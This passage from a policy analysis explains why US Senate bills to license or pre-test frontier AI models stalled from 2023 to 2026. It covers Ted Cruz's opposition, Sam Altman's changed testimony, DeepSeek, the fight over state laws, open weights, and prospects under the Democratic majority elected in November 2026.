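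The Senate's leaders also had other priorities. FedScoop's *First crack at comprehensive AI legislation coming early 2024* reported that Maria Cantwell, who then chaired the Commerce Committee, was preparing a series of AI bills with majority leader Chuck Schumer's support, on subjects including deepfakes, jobs, bias, privacy and national security. One expert thought there might also be a bill on extreme risks from models costing $10 billion or more, far more than the example model would cost to train. Another, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, saw some agreement between the parties but "nothing that's clearly going to go all the way".

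### The bills that cleared committee

Hammond was right even about the easier subjects. S. 3312 and S. 4178 both had Republican sponsors and cleared the committee under a Democratic chair, but both died on 3 January. The formal report on S. 3312 had not reached the Senate until 18 December, according to the official record of the Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024* (2024), one day before Romney's group introduced its own bill.

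Opposition to licensing cannot be the whole explanation, because bills that had no licensing requirement failed too. At the May 2025 hearing, according to the transcript published by Lima-Strong, Cantwell said the committee had passed seven bills, including these two, that "got stuck in the lame duck". She appeared to blame Ted Cruz, by then the chairman, for not being ready to negotiate. She was not a neutral witness, since they were her committee's bills, but Cruz's public statements fit her account. On the day of the July 2024 markup, he accused the committee of taking the first steps towards "heavy-handed AI regulation", in a statement on the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz* page.

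Cruz's objection also complicates the comparison, because some of the resistance to S. 4178 may have been indirect resistance to licensing. He regarded even modest standards as a first step toward broader regulation, and at the 2025 hearing he called standards a "code word for regulation", according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

Other explanations are less ideological. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026), Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg listed other AI bills, on election deepfakes, political advertising and personal data, that failed under Schumer despite bipartisan support. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations. Hickok and Rotenberg put part of the blame on Schumer, because he had held nine AI forums behind closed doors and the public never heard the case for acting. They had objected to the closed meetings at the time, and their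 claim is hard to test. Blumenthal's open hearings, held the same year as the forums, produced no law either.

Congress has passed very little AI legislation. Kraus (2026), in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*, counted one major AI bill passed between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and January 2026. That was the Take It Down Act, which covers sexual images published without consent, including AI-made ones. A bill about a harm that voters have already seen, with identifiable victims, is much easier to pass than one about a weapon that nobody has yet built with a model's help. Hawley's bills show the same difference. In April 2026, Reason considered his GUARD Act, which would keep children away from AI companions, the most likely of the AI bills then pending to become law. It had 12 cosponsors, compared with two for S. 2938.

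### Cruz and the SANDBOX Act

Cruz took over the Commerce Committee in January 2025, and no other senator had as much power over AI legislation. Kraus calculated that about 37% of the Senate's AI bills in that Congress fell within his committee's jurisdiction, compared with 16% for the next busiest committee. Broadband Breakfast's *Thune Hands Cruz Chairman's Gavel at Senate Commerce Committee* (2025) quoted him as saying on his podcast, "I can decide what bills get marked up and what bills don't." He accused Democrats of wanting a European system of prior approval for AI, which he called "a terrible idea".

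His alternative was the SANDBOX Act, which he introduced on 10 September 2025, nineteen days before S. 2938. It would let a company apply for a waiver from a federal regulation that hindered its AI product. The agency responsible for the regulation would consider the company's plans to reduce foreseeable risks and decide whether to grant the waiver. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy could overrule a refusal. Each waiver would last up to two years, and a company could renew it four times, for a maximum of ten years.

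Kraus notes that the programme could waive regulations but not laws passed by Congress. This limit would have affected open weights differently under the two frontier bills. Any waiting period under S. 5616 would have had to come from a Commerce Department regulation, so the example model's developer could have asked for a waiver, though it would have had to make a convincing case about the biological risk. The main duties in S. 2938 are in the bill itself, so a waiver could not have removed them.

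The SANDBOX Act would have done little for open developers at the time because, apart from export controls, hardly any federal regulation covered publishing weights. Its significance was political, because Cruz presented it as the first part of a "light-touch" framework. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* named the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the Information Technology Industry Council among its supporters. Given that framework, Cruz was unlikely to use his time as the committee's chairman on a bill that required developers to hand their weights to the Department of Energy.

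It is still an inference that Cruz blocked S. 2938. His statements show that he opposed prior approval, and as committee chairman he could ignore the bill, but he does not seem to have said that he was blocking it. His own bill, the SANDBOX Act, makes the inference weaker. LegisLetter's *S. 2750* shows that in May 2026 it had got no further in his committee than S. 2938, so a bill can evidently sit there untouched even when the chairman doesn't dislike it.

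Cruz's views on catastrophic risk also seem to have changed. In September 2026 he was negotiating with John Thune and Amy Klobuchar over a power to block unsafe models, so he had apparently stopped opposing every restriction on release. Such a power is closer to the Romney group's bill than to anything in his 2025 framework.

### Altman in 2023 and 2025

The industry's support for licences had weakened by the time Hawley and Blumenthal had a bill to offer. Altman, who had asked for licences in 2023, told the Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025 that requiring developers to have their systems vetted before release would be "disastrous". Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) set the two appearances side by side and noted that a different party was now in power. The senators were largely friendly and deferential this time, according to Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges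 lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S.*

The change was sharper for OpenAI than for the other companies that testified. Cantwell asked all four witnesses whether NIST should set AI standards. The executives from Microsoft, AMD and CoreWeave said yes. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." He objected to having to wait for permission, but not to the government holding his company's weights. Later in the hearing, he mentioned that OpenAI had given a copy to the national laboratories.

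*A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* guessed that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood in Washington. If so, his testimony was partly a result of the political change and can't be its main cause. It still helped opponents of a testing law, who could now quote the man who had made licensing respectable.

The timing suggests that the industry's position mattered less than people on both sides assume. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Microsoft supported some form of licensing, and no licensing bill followed. In September 2026 Altman and other leaders agreed with Dario Amodei's call to slow development, and S. 2938 still did not advance. WLRN reported that President Trump responded by asking when the leaders of an industry had ever wanted regulation that would bankrupt them.

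Chemical Facility Security News said industry opposition might stop S. 2938, but named no company. Lobbying disclosures would not show which companies opposed the bill, because companies must list the bills they lobbied on but not their position on them.

### DeepSeek and the AI Action Plan

DeepSeek published its open R1 model on 20 January 2025. R1 came close to the best American reasoning models at a much lower price, and opponents of restrictions used it to update an old argument. They said programmers around the world build on whichever free model is best. If American developers had to wait for a review, they argued, Chinese models would fill the gap, and other countries would come to depend on technology shaped by the Chinese government.

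Witnesses at the May hearing made most of this argument. Microsoft's Brad Smith said the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted would win the race with China. Lisa Su, head of the chipmaker AMD, called open ecosystems a cornerstone of American leadership. A clip on Dailymotion shows Cruz questioning Altman about DeepSeek. Afterwards, Cruz told Fox News Digital that losing to China would be "catastrophic" (Fox Business, *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*).

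The argument was less relevant to the actual bills than its supporters implied, because an American company could have matched DeepSeek and published the weights while staying well below the threshold in either bill. It applies only to larger models that open developers might train later.

R1 also came too late to explain some of the failures. S. 5616 had expired seventeen days earlier, and the 2023 framework had been idle for over a year. China had already come up repeatedly at the July 2024 markup, according to DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate*, and Romney's group had anticipated the objection. It put "American Dominance" in its bill's title, and *King, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan "Preserving American Dominance in AI Act"* (Office of Senator Angus King, 2024) promised that the proposed new office would help keep the American industry ahead. DeepSeek may have discouraged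 the remaining sponsors from trying again that January, but none of them has given that as a reason.

Hawley saw DeepSeek as a reason for more restrictions. Nine days after R1's release, he introduced a bill to ban imports of Chinese AI technology and exports of American AI technology to China. Critics worried the bill would make it a crime to download DeepSeek's weights. S. 2938, which he and Blumenthal introduced eight months later, also covered open-source releases.

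By then the White House's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, had encouraged open-weight models, partly because other countries might adopt them as standards, and had left the decision to release them to developers. It also called for CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, but requiring developers to join a testing programme before an open release plainly conflicted with the plan.

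The plan could not stop Congress from passing a bill, but Republican senators knew from it where the president stood. Cruz cited its support for regulatory sandboxes when he introduced his own bill. A Commerce subcommittee held a hearing on the plan the same day (Senate Commerce Committee, *AI've Got a Plan*, 2025), so the committee evidently had time for AI that autumn.

### The fight over state laws

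Much of Congress's effort on AI in 2025 went instead into deciding whether states should be allowed to regulate it. Republicans tried to put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into that summer's budget bill. In July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* recounts. Supporters tried again with the annual defence bill and failed. In December Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to act against state laws that he thought would hold back innovation.

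The July vote is the clearest recorded test of the Senate's opinion on AI regulation in these years, but it does not show that most senators supported a federal licence. Senators refused to remove the states' rules while Congress had none to replace them. Some of the 99, including Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, would have opposed a federal licence.

In March 2026, the White House renewed its call for a single national standard. Six Democratic senators led by Brian Schatz responded with a bill to cancel the December order, under which the administration would withhold federal money from states with AI laws it disliked (Maui Now's *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump's AI Moratorium* (2026)).

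Disagreement over state laws made any frontier-model bill harder to write. Many Republicans wanted a federal law mainly because it would replace state laws, while most Democrats wanted it to set a minimum that states could exceed. Senators who agreed about testing models for biological weapons risks could still disagree about what should happen to California's rules. The disagreement clearly affected the 2026 talks, whose draft would have overridden state laws. Its effect on S. 2938 is unknown, because negotiations over that bill never began.

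### How much open weights counted

Open-model companies and their investors had fought a similar proposal in California. In 2024 the state's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill by state senator Scott Wiener that also used a threshold of 10^26 operations. Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against it, arguing partly that it would make developers responsible for what other people did with open weights. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. His stated reason was that a law aimed at the largest models could miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous, so even here it is unclear how much the open-weight argument mattered.

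Nothing as well documented happened in the Senate. Meta and IBM publicly opposed licensing, but Brooks's criticism of the Romney group's framework came in August 2025, after both the framework and the bill had failed. The published attacks on S. 2938, such as Dean Ball's, were mostly about AI in general, and Reason objected to the time and money that every developer would spend on compliance. Cruz's objection to prior approval was just as broad and would have applied fully to a bill that exempted open models.

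Open developers also had little reason to fight these bills, because none of their models was over the threshold. It therefore seems unlikely that open weights were the deciding issue for either bill. They probably had more influence on the executive branch's position, first in the Action Plan and then in the exemption that officials described in August 2026. A senator drafting a new bill now faces an administration that has twice chosen not to restrict open models.

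### After the November 2026 election

Democrats will take over both chambers in January, with 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House, according to Lau and colleagues. Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer as their leader on 1 December. His spokeswoman had promised "comprehensive legislation" on AI's risks to national security, workers and consumers (WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*).

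Cantwell is in line to chair the Commerce Committee again, and she now wants more than she did in 2024. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes a plan for federal standards on catastrophic risks, including biological and chemical threats. Independent auditors would verify that a developer meets the standards before it releases a covered model. A bill that made passing the audit a condition of release would keep the example model private until it passed. The outline doesn't say which models it would cover or whether anyone could forbid a release after a failed audit, two of the gaps that Hawley and Blumenthal left in 2023.

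Mark Warner, who may chair the Intelligence Committee, has proposed a NIST-led process to test and verify models. According to Crowell & Moring, he would also prohibit software designed to bypass AI safety controls. That could make it illegal to offer a tool that removes refusals from an open model. The ban would be hard to enforce because the same fine-tuning software has thousands of harmless uses.

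Of the seven senators behind the original proposals, Hawley, Blumenthal, Moran, King and Hassan have terms that run past January. Romney has left the Senate, and Jack Reed's seat was on the ballot in November in a state that reliably elects Democrats. Hawley has meanwhile turned to liability, with a bill that would let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking.

The new majority may also lose time deciding which committee should handle AI. John Hickenlooper wants a select committee to bring the Senate's AI work together, and says there is a perception that "we haven't done anything". Cruz thinks taking the subject away from his committee "makes no sense", and in the House some incoming Democratic chairs are resisting a similar idea because it would cut into their jurisdictions. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* adds that Democrats disagree among themselves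 about licensing and liability. Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new agency exists, which would leave very little for Cantwell's audits to cover.

If all 56 Democrats vote together, they will need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes for cloture. Hawley and Moran have both sponsored bills of this kind. Thune and Cruz were negotiating one in September, and Cruz said after the election that he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk. Four Republican votes are conceivable, but Thune and Cruz would probably want to override state laws in return, and National Law Review expects Democrats to refuse.

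Overriding a veto would be much harder. It would take 67 senators and 290 members of a full House, including at least eleven Republican senators and about thirty House Republicans. Trump has called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", and in November he wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", his administration's name for AI (MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*).

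His position may be less fixed than it sounds. According to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Bloomberg reported in July that the administration was considering an independent regulator to vet frontier models, modelled on the body that oversees American stockbrokers. Sanders said Trump was a good politician who "changes his mind every day" (interview in McQue, 2026, *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*). In an NBC exit poll, 39% of Republicans said AI and data centres had been a crucial or major factor in their vote.

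Congress could also put a testing requirement into a bill that the president would not want to veto, such as the annual defence bill. Lawmakers from both parties were already trying to attach limits on chip exports to this year's version. Trump did veto one in December 2020, partly because it left Section 230 in place, but Congress overrode him.
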